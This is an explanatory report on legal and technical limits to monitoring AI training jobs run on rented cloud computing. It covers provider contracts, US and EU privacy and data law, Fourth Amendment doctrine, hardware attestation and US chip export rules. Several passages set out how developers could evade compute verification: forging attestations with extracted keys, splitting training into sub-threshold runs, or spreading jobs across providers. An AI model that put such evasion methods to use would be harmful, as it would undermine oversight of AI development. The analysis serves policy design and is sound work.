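| Limit on compensation | The past 12 months' fees for the service, and nothing for the value of content | Not covered by the addendum | The past 12 months' fees, with no limit for infringing intellectual property |

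### What could a customer claim?

If AWS leaked a customer's model, the customer would probably recover little, because AWS's limits on compensation also apply to leaks. Suppose a start-up had paid AWS $8 million for the service over the past year, and its model was worth $50 million. Its compensation would be capped at $8 million, and the exclusions for lost profits and the value of content might rule out its two largest losses. A customer in the EU could probably escape these limits if AWS had sent the model deliberately.

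The start-up would do better to stop the disclosure before it happens. Despite the arbitration clause, AWS's US customers may go to court to prevent the misuse of intellectual property, but they would have to know what AWS was planning. AWS promises notice of legal demands, but because it has promised never to make a voluntary disclosure, it has no procedure for announcing one.

Google risks greater liability if it leaks a customer's model. The liability cap in its terms does not apply if Google infringes the customer's intellectual property rights, which the terms define to include trade secrets. The customer could therefore argue that Google owes it the model's full value.

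### Why usage records are easier to share

AWS promises to use account information only as its privacy notice allows. The notice lets AWS release personal information to comply with the law, enforce its agreements, or protect the rights, property or security of AWS, its customers "or others". AWS could therefore make a reasonable case for giving a customer's name to a body investigating a dangerous training job. Microsoft may give a third party the customer's basic contact information so the third party can ask the customer directly.

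Usage records have even less protection at AWS. Section 1.4 of the customer agreement does not cover them, and the confidentiality clause in section 11.9 protects only Amazon's secrets. The agreement does not stop AWS from telling an outsider how many chips a company rented, unless the record contains personal or account information.

Microsoft's addendum is stricter. Its restrictions on disclosure cover any data that is the customer's confidential information under the main agreement, which could include the size of a cluster. For its own business operations, Microsoft may compile statistics from usage logs only for billing, commissions and partner incentives, internal planning, and financial reporting, a list that does not include checking compliance with a treaty.

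Google's terms are less clear. They protect information that one party "discloses" to the other, but Google measures usage with its own tools, so it could argue that the customer never disclosed the usage records. The customer could reply that it revealed the size of its project by ordering the machines.

Large developers can remove the doubt by negotiating a broad confidentiality clause, as Meta did with CoreWeave.

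### The Stored Communications Act

US law also treats content and records differently, with an odd result for treaty verification. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what a provider may voluntarily disclose, mainly in section 2702 (FindLaw, 2024). A provider may not knowingly disclose the contents of customers' communications to "any person or entity" unless an exception applies. For other records about a customer, the ban covers only disclosure to a "governmental entity".

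govinfo's *Title 18*, the official text of this part of US law, defines a governmental entity as a department or agency of the United States, of a state or of a political subdivision of a state. The definition leaves out foreign governments and international organisations.

| Who would receive the information | Customer content | Account information and usage records |
|---|---|---|
| A US federal, state or local agency | Forbidden without an exception | Forbidden without an exception |
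| A foreign government | Forbidden without an exception | Not forbidden by this section |
| An international verification body | Forbidden without an exception | Not forbidden by this section |

AWS could therefore tell a verification body in Geneva that a customer had rented 10,000 chips, but it could not volunteer this to the US Department of Commerce unless an exception applied. Treaties often rely on national authorities to collect information from companies, and the US authority would need either a law requiring the reports or the customers' consent. If AWS gave records to the Geneva body merely so that it would pass them to the US government, a court might well treat that as disclosure to the government.

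The Act's emergency exception lets a provider give content or records to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure "without delay". The exception would fit a customer who was using a model to plan an imminent attack, but it fits poorly if the model is unfinished and might become dangerous in six months. AWS's contract would still forbid AWS to disclose content in either case, because the Act permits emergency disclosure but does not require it.

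Consent is a more useful exception. A customer can agree to the disclosure of both its content and its records, and the provider does not need consent from everyone whose messages appear in the training data. The customer could give this consent through a clause in its cloud contract. A clause that named the recipient and the records would be safer than one that let the provider share information with third parties in general, because a customer could say it never understood the general wording to cover treaty inspectors.

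### Does the Act cover rented machines?

The Act probably covers ordinary cloud training. It applies to a "remote computing service", which the text on govinfo defines as providing computer storage or processing to the public by means of an electronic communications system. That describes AWS well. The Act protects material that customers send electronically and material "created by means of computer processing" of what they sent. A trained model fits those words well, though Congress did not have AI in mind in 1986.

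These restrictions may not cover training data that a customer shipped on hard drives instead of sending electronically. They also may not cover a company that rents a whole data centre to a single developer, because it might not be serving "the public".

A provider's right to read its customers' content may take that content outside the Act's protection. The Act protects content that a remote computing service holds solely to provide storage or processing, if the provider has no authority to access it to provide other services. In July 2024, a California appeals court ruled in *Snap v. Superior Court* that the Act didn't cover social media companies that could access and use customers' information for their own business. EFF, a digital-rights group, asked the California Supreme Court to overrule the decision, arguing that people can reasonably expect a provider not to disclose their communications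 even if it has access to them.

If the appeals court was right, a provider that added a broad inspection clause to its contract might also remove its customers' protection under the Act. AWS's narrow terms make this unlikely for customers on rented machines. CoreWeave's standard terms are riskier for customers because they let CoreWeave read "any information" for several purposes. CoreWeave's customers could still argue that enforcing a computing service's rules is part of providing the service, unlike a social network's exploitation of users' messages for its own business.

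A customer can sue a provider that knowingly violates the Act. If a US agency wilfully violates it, the customer can sue the United States for its actual damages or $10,000, whichever is greater.

### Personal data in Europe

Suppose a hospital group in the EU trains a diagnostic model on patients' records. Under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, the group is the "controller" because it decides why and how to use the records. The cloud provider is a "processor" because it handles them on the group's behalf. Under Article 28, the processor must follow the controller's documented instructions unless EU or member-state law requires otherwise, so an order under US or Chinese law does not qualify as an exception.

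A provider that sent the records to a verification body on its own initiative would be acting as a controller and would need its own legal justification. The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data to international organisations and to countries outside the EU, so a verification body would need approved safeguards even if EU countries had helped to found it. Fines for unlawful transfers can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

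A cloud contract can supply some of the necessary instructions. Microsoft's addendum treats the customer's agreement, the product documentation and the customer's settings as the customer's complete instructions. If the agreement contained a monitoring clause, Microsoft could say the customer had instructed it to monitor. But the hospital group would still need a lawful reason to share its patients' records with inspectors, and the patients never accepted the cloud contract.

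### The EU Data Act and foreign orders

Most of what a developer wants to protect is non-personal data. Article 32 of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers such data, including training code and power readings, when cloud providers hold it in the EU. As adopted, the article requires providers to take technical, legal and organisational measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining the data where that would conflict with EU or national law.

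A foreign court judgment or agency decision is enforceable under Article 32 if it rests on an international agreement with the EU or a member state. Without such an agreement, a provider that would risk breaking EU law by complying may comply only if the foreign legal system requires orders to be specific and to give reasons, and lets the provider object before a court that can take EU legal interests into account. Even then, the provider should hand over as little as possible. It must tell the customer first, unless law enforcement requires secrecy.

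A provider can face conflicting duties under US and EU law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US providers must produce data they control even if they store it abroad. Suppose a US court issued a warrant for a model that a developer was training in Microsoft's Dutch data centre. If the model was a trade secret under Dutch law and no international agreement covered the warrant, Microsoft would have to work out whether the warrant met the Data Act's conditions. If it didn't, Microsoft might have to break either the CLOUD Act or the Data Act.

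An AI treaty could be the international agreement that Article 32 calls for. However, the article refers to agreements with the country making the request, and a verification body is not a country. The EU could avoid this problem by joining the treaty and passing a law that named the body and the records it could demand. Providers that answered the body's requests would then be complying with EU law.

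Article 32 is also less of an obstacle if the customer agrees to the disclosure. The most likely conflict with EU law is a breach of the customer's own trade secrets, and a customer may choose to reveal those.

### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law protects information that has commercial value because it is secret, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer's training code, choice of data and unreleased models easily qualify. In the United States and the EU, a company that reveals such information in breach of a duty of confidence can face damages and a court order to stop. US courts can award additional damages of up to twice the ordinary amount if the company acted wilfully and maliciously, though AWS customers would first have to overcome the exclusions in their contract.

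Usage records are less likely to qualify. They can be valuable, since a rival could use the size and timing of a rental to guess when a new model was coming. But a customer on AWS's standard terms would struggle to show that AWS had a duty to keep them secret, because AWS never promised to. A customer with a negotiated agreement could point to its confidentiality clause.

The provider's employees have more freedom to disclose trade secrets than the provider does. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects an individual who reveals a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An AWS engineer could rely on it to report an illegal training job to a US agency, but not to report the job directly to an international body. The EU's trade-secrets directive excuses people who reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing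 or illegal activity" to protect the public interest, and it does not list permitted recipients. Its wording might also cover reporting a training job that exceeded a treaty's limit without breaking any law.

### What encryption hides

All these rules matter only if the provider has something to disclose. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes ways the three largest cloud companies let customers prevent that. AWS has encrypted new files in its S3 storage service by default since January 2023, and Google encrypts stored customer content by default. This protects the files from thieves, but a provider that manages the keys can still decrypt them. Customers who want to keep the provider out can control the keys themselves. If they hold the keys outside the provider's systems, the provider can hand over only encrypted files in response to a court order.

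Encrypted storage does not protect a training job while it is running, because the chips have to decrypt the data to compute with it. Confidential computing protects the job during this time. On an Nvidia H100, the first of Nvidia's AI chips to support it, the customer's software runs in a protected part of the main processor's memory. The software checks that the AI chip is genuine and sets up encryption keys with it. Data then travels to the chip encrypted, and the chip decrypts it internally, where the provider's software can't read it.

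Protecting a large training job this way is harder than protecting a model that answers questions on a few chips. The chips in a training cluster constantly exchange results, so the connections between them need protection too, and encrypting that traffic can slow the job. Nvidia's newer chips protect more of these connections.

Contractual promises about staff access vary in strength. AWS's promise about its Nitro machines rests on their design. Lu explains that staff maintain the machines through a small set of commands, none of which can reach customer data. Microsoft promises that its staff have no *standing* access to customer data in its core online services, so an employee can still get temporary access, with management oversight, when the service requires it. In both cases the customer must trust the provider to run its systems as described. With confidential computing, the customer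 relies more on the chip manufacturers and can check the state of the machine for itself.

Lu argues that a rule requiring providers to report on the contents of training jobs could conflict with these systems as well as with the contracts. To comply, some providers might have to build tools to get around their own encryption. Microsoft's addendum also bars it from giving third parties its platform encryption keys or the ability to break the encryption.

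Encryption does much less to hide usage records. The provider still knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, and it can measure their power draw from outside. It may lose some detail, because Nvidia's confidential mode turns off performance counters that could reveal something about the customer's work. Those counters also help measure how much computing a job has actually done.

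### How attestation could prove a fact without exposing files

Attestation could replace some of that lost information. An attestation is a report, signed by the hardware, of what software a machine is running. An inspector could obtain one roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and certifies that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. As the machine starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads. Changing one character of the software would change the fingerprint.
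3. The inspector sends a random number, which prevents the customer from reusing an old report.
4. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprints, its security settings and the random number.
5. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the fingerprints against a list of approved software.

The report shows that a genuine chip loaded certain software, but not how much computing a job used. For that, the approved software has to include a measuring program. Suppose a treaty limited training to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The developer could run its secret code under a program that recorded the size of the model and the amount of training data. For common designs, a standard estimate of the computing used in training is

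6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where tokens are the fragments of words on which the model trains. With 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the result is

6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × 10<sup>13</sup> = 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The measuring program would sign this number and keep the other two secret, so the inspector would learn that the job was below the limit but not how large the model was or how much data it used. A similar program could confirm that the developer had run a particular safety test, or that the training data contained no files from a prohibited list.

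The developer could also send the signed result directly to the inspector. The provider would then disclose nothing, so neither its confidentiality promises nor the Stored Communications Act would prevent the transfer.

### What the customer has to do

Attestation works only if the customer cooperates. The customer has to rent chips that support it, switch on confidential mode and run the measuring program throughout the job. It also has to let someone examine how its code interacts with that program, since a training job might otherwise be written to feed the program false figures. A trusted third party could examine the code and tell the inspector only whether the arrangement is sound.

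An inspector would also need to know that the reports covered all of the customer's chips. A customer with 10,000 chips could provide honest reports for 8,000 of them and secretly train another model on the rest. The provider's billing records would reveal the other 2,000, so attestation works better alongside such records than as a substitute for them.

### Known weaknesses

Physical access to the machines is the most serious weakness. In 2025, several research teams used inexpensive equipment to defeat the protections on Intel and AMD server processors, in some cases extracting the keys that sign attestations. Anyone with such a key could sign a false report that looked genuine. One team showed that its attack could also undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips.

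A cloud customer normally can't touch the machines it rents, so its reports should be harder to forge than those of a developer that owns its data centre. But the provider has physical access to the machines, and attestation alone would not stop it from helping a customer hide a training job, whether by choice or on its government's orders. Inspectors would also need tamper-evident equipment or site visits.

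Software flaws are easier to deal with, because manufacturers can release updates and an inspector can reject reports from machines that lack them. But a newly discovered flaw casts doubt on earlier reports. Everyone also has to trust the manufacturer, because it certifies the keys. China might not accept a report that depended entirely on the honesty of Nvidia, a US company.

Even a perfectly secure report can be misleading if it covers only part of the training. A developer could train a model in five runs, each below the limit, and provide an accurate report for each. The measuring program could record a fingerprint of the model at the start and end of every run, so that inspectors could see when one run continued another. But the developer might slightly alter the model on another machine between runs, which would change the fingerprint. To prevent this, inspectors could accept only runs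 that began from scratch or from the exact model that an earlier attested run had produced.

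## When does monitoring under a provider's terms become a government search?

A US cloud provider that reads a customer's training data on its own initiative may breach its contract, but it does not violate the Constitution, because the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches binds only the government. If the provider reads the data on the government's behalf, the Amendment restricts the provider as it would a police officer. The government then usually needs a warrant, which a judge may issue only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime.

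In the constitutional sense, a search occurs when the government intrudes on a person's expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. A court therefore has to decide whether the monitoring counts as the government's or the provider's own, and whether the customer could expect privacy in the material monitored. Lu examined both questions for cloud providers in fall 2025. Nearly all the rulings she relied on about providers' own searches concern images of child sexual abuse, because email and storage companies routinely scan for them. The companies report what they find to a national clearing house, which passes it to the police.

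### When is a provider working for the government?

The Supreme Court has not set a clear test, so the regional federal appeals courts, or circuits, use their own tests. The Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government or to serve its own ends. In the Sixth and Eighth Circuits, a company counts as a government agent if it performs a public function, if the government compelled the search, or if the two cooperated.

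A company's motive can therefore decide the case. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), the Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's bare statement that it had an independent business purpose for scanning. A cloud provider could similarly say that it inspects training jobs to enforce its acceptable-use policy. Lu thinks this explanation would be hard to believe for a new inspection programme, because if AWS began examining its customers' models just after a law required it, the law would be the obvious reason.

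A duty to report is different from a duty to search. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit held that Google was not a government agent, even though federal law required it to report any child sexual abuse images it knew about. No law required Google to look for them.

The government can also turn a company into its agent without compelling it to search. In *Skinner* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that allowed railway companies to test some employees for alcohol and drugs but did not require it. The Fourth Amendment still applied, because the government had removed the legal barriers to testing and made clear that it wanted the results. A law that merely permitted cloud providers to scan training data and share what they found might also bring those scans under the Fourth Amendment.

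### What if the provider's software finds something first?

Under the private search doctrine, the government may repeat a search that a private party has already made, but it needs a warrant to go further. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a company received boxes of film by mistake, opened them and read the labels, but could not make out what was on the film. The Supreme Court held that FBI agents needed a warrant to run the films through a projector.

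The circuits disagree about how this applies when only software has examined a file. Google calculates a "hash", a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint, for each image its staff have judged illegal, and searches users' files for matches. In *Miller*, the Sixth Circuit considered a match so reliable that police who opened the file learned nothing Google had not already seen. The Fifth Circuit had reached a similar result in 2018. According to the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law's *Hashing It Out*, the whole case against Miller stemmed from the hash match.

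In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that a government agent conducted a search by opening email attachments that no Google employee had opened, because the agent learned more than Google knew. An employee might once have viewed identical images in another user's account, but the court found this irrelevant because Fourth Amendment rights are personal. The Tenth Circuit had ruled much the same way in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), about an email that AOL had flagged but not examined. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit added that a match to a known image may well justify a warrant but does not remove the need for one.

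The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and its many data centres, is the latest appeals court to take this side. In *United States v. Lowers* (2026), Google's software had flagged 156 files, and its staff had opened 31 of them. A detective later opened at least three of the others without a warrant, and the court held that this was an illegal search. The court still upheld Lowers's conviction, because the police found the evidence used against him months later, after a series of other events.

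The usual remedy for an illegal search is to exclude the evidence from a criminal trial, and *Lowers* shows that even this is uncertain. An agency that only wanted to stop a training job might not care whether it could use the evidence at trial. The customer would then have to ask a court to block the inspections.

If a provider's classifier flagged a training job as malicious, officials in most of these circuits could read the report, but they would need a warrant to open code or data that no employee had opened. Even under the Sixth Circuit's approach, the government would probably struggle to justify opening those files without a warrant. A hash match can identify a copy of a known image with near certainty, but no classifier can identify a new model's purpose that reliably.

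Lu points out that this creates a dilemma for providers. The government can rely more safely on the private search doctrine if employees check each flagged job, but the provider looks more like a government agent if they check mainly for the government's benefit.

### Is clicking "accept" consent?

The government does not need a warrant if the person it searches has freely consented. Some courts have found that users consented to searches by accepting a provider's terms, or that the terms left them with no reasonable expectation of privacy. Other courts have given the terms little weight.

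| Case | Service | What the terms said | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Warshak* (Sixth Circuit, 2010) | NuVox email | NuVox may access subscriber information to run and protect the service | The user kept his rights |
| *DiTomasso* (New York federal trial court, 2014) | AOL and the chat service Omegle | AOL may give illegal users' messages to the police; Omegle may share its monitoring results with others, including the police | Users of both kept an expectation of privacy, but AOL's users had consented to searches |
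| *Bohannon* (California federal trial court, 2020) | Microsoft OneDrive storage | Microsoft may open folders when necessary to enforce its terms | The search was reasonable because the user had agreed to it |
| *Pauli* (Minnesota appeals court) | Dropbox storage | Dropbox may check files for compliance and disclose information to prevent abuse | The user had no rights left in the files |

These rulings are less firm than they look. Minnesota's supreme court upheld the result in *Pauli* on the different ground that Dropbox was acting privately, and an appeals court did the same in *DiTomasso*. In *Warshak*, the judges left open the possibility that a broad enough agreement could defeat a user's expectation of privacy.

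In *Terms of Service and Fourth Amendment Rights* (2024), the law professor Orin Kerr found that most courts that had recently considered whether terms of service affect customers' Fourth Amendment rights had treated the terms as decisive. He argued that they were wrong because Fourth Amendment rights are rights against the government, and a contract between a company and its customer only settles what those two owe each other.

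Kerr based his argument on older cases about shared and rented spaces. In 1968 the Supreme Court held that a union official kept his Fourth Amendment rights in an office he shared with colleagues, because he could still expect the state to stay out. In 2018 it held that a driver did not lose those rights in a rental car merely because the rental contract did not list him. A tenant who breaks the lease also keeps them until the landlord evicts him. According to Kerr, the courts that ruled the other way borrowed their reasoning from cases about government employees, where the employer that announced the monitoring was the government itself.

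On this view, a cloud customer that trains a model the terms forbid is like the tenant who breaks the lease. The police gain no right to open the customer's files, even if the breach entitles AWS to end the contract.

The best argument against Kerr is that people can agree to a search in advance. The Seventh Circuit said so in *Adkinson* (2019), where a phone customer's contract let T-Mobile share his records to protect others. Kerr replies that few people read terms of service and even fewer understand them. That reply is more convincing for someone storing holiday photos than for an AI developer whose lawyers spent weeks on the contract. If such a developer signed a clause saying its provider would scan training data on behalf of a named US agency, a court might well treat the signature as consent.

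In *Just Published*, a Volokh Conspiracy post about his article, Kerr noted that the US Justice Department had been arguing the opposite in the appeals courts. He warned that a government victory there would largely defeat claims to Fourth Amendment protection online.

Since then, the most important rulings have favoured users. In *Maher*, the Second Circuit held that Google's terms did not allow police to open a user's file without a warrant. The judges quoted Kerr's article but avoided a general rule about terms of service, according to the extract on The Volokh Conspiracy. In *Lowers*, Thacker held that Google's warning that it may analyse content for illegal material reduced users' privacy but did not end it. She wrote that hotel guests know housekeeping will come in but do not expect the police to follow. The circuits remain divided, because she declined to follow a 2003 Eleventh Circuit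 ruling that Federal Express customers lost all privacy in their packages when the shipping label said the company might open them.

Terms of service can also strengthen a customer's position. The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned a record of phone locations that Google kept for its users. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, treated Google's user agreement as evidence that the record was Chatrie's property. In the agreement, Google called the record the user's information and promised to protect it from unauthorised access. AWS uses the term "Your Content" in its customer agreement and promises not to access that content without need, so an AWS customer could make the same argument. A customer whose provider reserved the right to read everything would have a weaker case.

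Lu found that none of the three largest cloud companies stated in its terms that it would monitor customers' content for law enforcement. She concluded that accepting those terms probably does not waive a customer's rights.

### What can a customer expect to keep private?

Encrypting data is good evidence that a customer wanted to keep it private, but a court must also find the expectation of privacy reasonable. Lu compares encryption to locking a briefcase, which courts have long treated as a reasonable way to keep its contents private. Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which the government has always been free to translate. The usual reply is that a good encryption key, unlike a foreign language, can't be learned by studying.

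Lu found no settled answer on whether customers could reasonably expect privacy in cloud storage. Rulings in 2026 have since strengthened customers' case for privacy without relying on encryption. Thacker compared a Google Drive account to a filing cabinet. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court described emails and documents on Google's servers as things a user reasonably views as his own. Training data and unfinished models fit that description quite well, although the case concerned one man's movements, not a company's files.

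Usage records have much less protection because of the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in 1976 to bank records and in 1979 to the numbers a telephone customer dialled. Lu expects it to cover records of how much computing a customer bought and used, because providers need these for ordinary business.

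*Chatrie* narrowed the third-party doctrine without abolishing it. The Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained two hours of location history from Google, even though Chatrie had turned the feature on. The majority considered location records far more revealing than bank records and thought that phone users did not "share" them in the normal sense. Gorsuch asked whether the majority was giving the doctrine "a quiet burial" for anything people do with smartphone apps.

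Even so, a company that orders 10,000 chips acts much more like a bank customer than like someone carrying a phone. A record of the order reveals little about anyone's private life. The customer would have a better argument that collecting power readings is a search if the readings were detailed enough to reconstruct its model. In *Kyllo* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to use a thermal imager to measure the heat coming from a house. But that ruling depended heavily on the special status of the home, which a rented cluster lacks.

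### Three monitoring schemes

Suppose a US law required cloud providers to report the total computing in each large rental. The providers would be acting for the government, but the third-party doctrine probably applies, in which case reporting the totals would not be a search of the customer. US law already requires companies to report every stock trade and details of airline passengers' travel, as Skorup notes in *Tech Companies’ Terms of Service Agreements Could Bring New Vitality*. A provider might object on its own behalf, since the records are its property. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to contest a demand before facing a penalty. A reporting law could avoid that problem by letting providers challenge a demand first.

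Lu also considers the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. The government may generally require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if this is not too burdensome, and a FLOP total should qualify. A provider could object more strongly to having to state whether a model could be used maliciously, because that is a judgement.

A second law might require providers to report breaches of their terms that they already knew about. Under *Miller*, this would not make them government agents. Lu reached that conclusion about a 2024 draft US rule on foreign customers, which required providers to report certain training runs they knew of but not to search for them. Officials could act on the report, but in most of the circuits that have ruled, they could not open files that nobody at the provider had opened. The larger practical weakness is that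 a provider that never examines training jobs will know of few breaches, and a reporting duty gives it a reason not to start examining them.

Under a third scheme, providers would scan training data whenever an agency asked, perhaps for genetic sequences of dangerous viruses. This is the clearest case of a government search, because a provider such as AWS would be reading customer content to get results the government wanted. Without a warrant or valid consent, the agency would need an exception to the warrant requirement.

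The government's best argument might be that the scan is a safety inspection. In *Skinner*, the Supreme Court upheld warrantless drug and alcohol tests of railway employees because the tests were meant to prevent accidents, not to gather evidence for prosecutions. But railways were already closely regulated, and their employees knew it. The argument would be stronger if Congress first created a licensing system for large training jobs, with inspections as a known condition.

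Direct consent to the government would also be a safer legal basis than a clause in a cloud contract. Kerr accepts that people can give up Fourth Amendment rights through agreements with the government. A developer could therefore sign an inspection agreement with a US agency, and the agency would not have to rely on the developer's contract with AWS.

The Fourth Amendment would not restrict an international verification body that asked for the scan. But it would probably apply if a US law compelled AWS to comply or if US officials had arranged the request.

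### Companies and customers abroad

American companies can invoke the Fourth Amendment, but the Supreme Court has long held that they have weaker claims to privacy than individuals do. In *Morton Salt* (1950), it allowed a federal agency to demand compliance reports from companies without suspecting a violation. That precedent would help an agency that wanted compute totals much more than one that wanted training data, which reveals far more and may contain other people's private information.

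The Fourth Amendment gives foreign customers outside the United States little or no protection. In *Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that it did not apply when US agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. A French company training a model in a French data centre could therefore hardly rely on the Amendment, even if the provider was American.

The law is less certain if the French company rents machines in Virginia. In *Mohamud* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that the government needed no warrant to collect a foreigner's emails inside the United States, because the foreigner was abroad. If courts applied this to cloud computing, a US agency could have AWS scan the French company's training data without a warrant, but would need one to scan an American rival's data stored in the same building. Other countries would then have good reason to reject a treaty that relied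 on US providers, because it would expose foreign developers to closer inspection than American ones.

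## Which public rules already reach cloud customers through their providers?

Governments can regulate cloud customers without searching anyone's files by putting a duty on the provider, or on whoever sells it chips. The provider then has to get the necessary facts from its customers. In practice it asks them questions, makes them promise that their answers are true, and cuts off those whose answers are unacceptable. Sanctions have long worked this way, and US rules on renting AI chips to Chinese companies have done so since November 2026.

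### Sanctions

US law forbids AWS to do business with certain people and companies. AWS can check customers' names against the official lists, but a company's name doesn't show who owns it. Section 11.6 of the AWS customer agreement therefore requires each customer to promise, in a contractual warranty, that the customer, its banks and anyone who owns or controls it are not under sanctions or on any list of restricted parties. These include the lists of the UN Security Council, the US government and the European Union.

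If the warranty is false, AWS can suspend the customer immediately. A company added to a sanctions list could lose its cluster the same day, even if its training job had not changed.

Like treaties, Security Council sanctions normally apply to companies only through domestic law. But under section 11.6, a customer on the UN list is in breach even if its own country never passed a law implementing the sanctions. An AI treaty could use the same approach.

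Section 11.6 also makes customers responsible for how they use the services and whom they serve. A start-up that rents a cluster from AWS and opens it to outside users therefore has to consider whether any of them are under sanctions.

### The 2024 proposal on foreign customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have given the government much more information about training jobs. US cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify who their foreign customers were and who ultimately owned them. They would also have had to report to the department when they knew that a foreign customer's order could result in a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The reports would have included an estimate of the amount of computing involved.

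The proposal was still a draft when Lu wrote about it in fall 2025. By then, the 2023 executive order behind its reporting duty was no longer in force. The identity checks were based on a separate order that President Trump signed in January 2021. The US export rules of January and November 2026 partly overlap with the proposal, but neither adopts it.

### Customer checks as a condition of buying chips

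The January 2026 rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that controls exports. Before the rule, the bureau presumed that it would refuse licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It now reviews applications case by case when the applicant can certify that the sale meets certain conditions (Federal Register, 2026).

One condition in the Federal Register concerns cloud customers and requires the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. These include parties barred under part 744 of the export regulations, which covers military users and companies on US blacklists. The applicant must also supply a list of remote end users.

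Suppose a Chinese cloud provider wants to buy H200s and rent them out. A robotics company in Shenzhen that rents some of them might have to answer questions that come from the US government, even though it has no contract with any American company. The provider has a reason to ask them, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security could refuse its next licence. But it might hesitate, because a 2021 Chinese law forbids companies to help carry out foreign sanctions that discriminate against Chinese businesses.

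The January rule kept the presumption of refusal for chips going to Chinese companies' sites outside China. A Chinese company could therefore get a licence more easily for an H200 in Shanghai than for the same chip in Malaysia.

In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, wherever the chips were going. Some exporters may have missed this because the bureau had stopped enforcing a separate chip control, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. A law firm's alert on Mondaq, a legal news site, advised exporters to identify a buyer's parent company before shipping. The guidance allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep running chips they already had.

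### Why the November rule starts with the chips

A Chinese company could avoid all these licences by renting chips. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014. A Malaysian data centre could buy Nvidia chips and rent them for AI training to a Beijing company that might not have been allowed to buy them. The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to restrict this too, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026), but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

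The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Because it is an "interim final rule", it applies even while the bureau accepts public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027. The new section 744.24 of the export regulations makes the licence for the chips depend on who will use them remotely, but the rule does not redefine cloud rental as an export.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will provide "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country in group D:5. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The bureau decides on licence applications case by case.

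If a data centre starts providing that much computing to a Chinese company after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, adds that this applies even to an operator that had no part in the original purchase. Operators therefore have to keep checking their customers for as long as they run the chips.

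Providers also can't protect themselves by not asking about their customers. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. The bureau expects data centres to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. The rule also covers indirect access, so a data centre that rents chips to a reseller has to find out who the reseller's customers are.

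AWS's existing warranty, in section 11.6, would not be enough for this, because most Chinese companies are on no sanctions list and could sign it truthfully. A provider needs to ask separately where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

### How much computing is "significant"?

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its maximum speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is working with. For an H100, at the 16-bit speed given earlier, the TPP is

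989 × 16 = 15,824.

Dividing the threshold by this figure gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3,

so 759 H100s exceed it. The choice of number format, which could double the earlier FLOP estimates, makes almost no difference here, because halving the number of bits cancels out the doubled speed.

This threshold is low for advanced AI. The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example is 13 times the threshold. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would need nearly 13 months to reach the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. However, TPP measures computing speed, not total computation. A customer that rented 800 chips for a week would exceed the TPP threshold, while one that trained on 700 chips for two years would not, even though it did far more computing.

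The total also depends on whose computing the operator counts. The rule's preamble refers in one place to computing for "an entity" and in another to computing for "companies". If two unrelated Chinese customers each rented 400 H100s, they would exceed the threshold only when combined. A cautious operator would combine them.

Operators must also add up computing across "linked data centers", which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a unified whole. A provider that rents a Chinese customer 500 H100s at each of two sites needs a licence if the sites are linked. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing that serves Chinese customers separate from the rest.

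A customer could avoid this threshold too by splitting a job among providers, for example by renting 700 chips from each of ten unrelated operators. The bureau could argue that a joint training job links the sites, but no operator would know about the other nine unless the customer told it.

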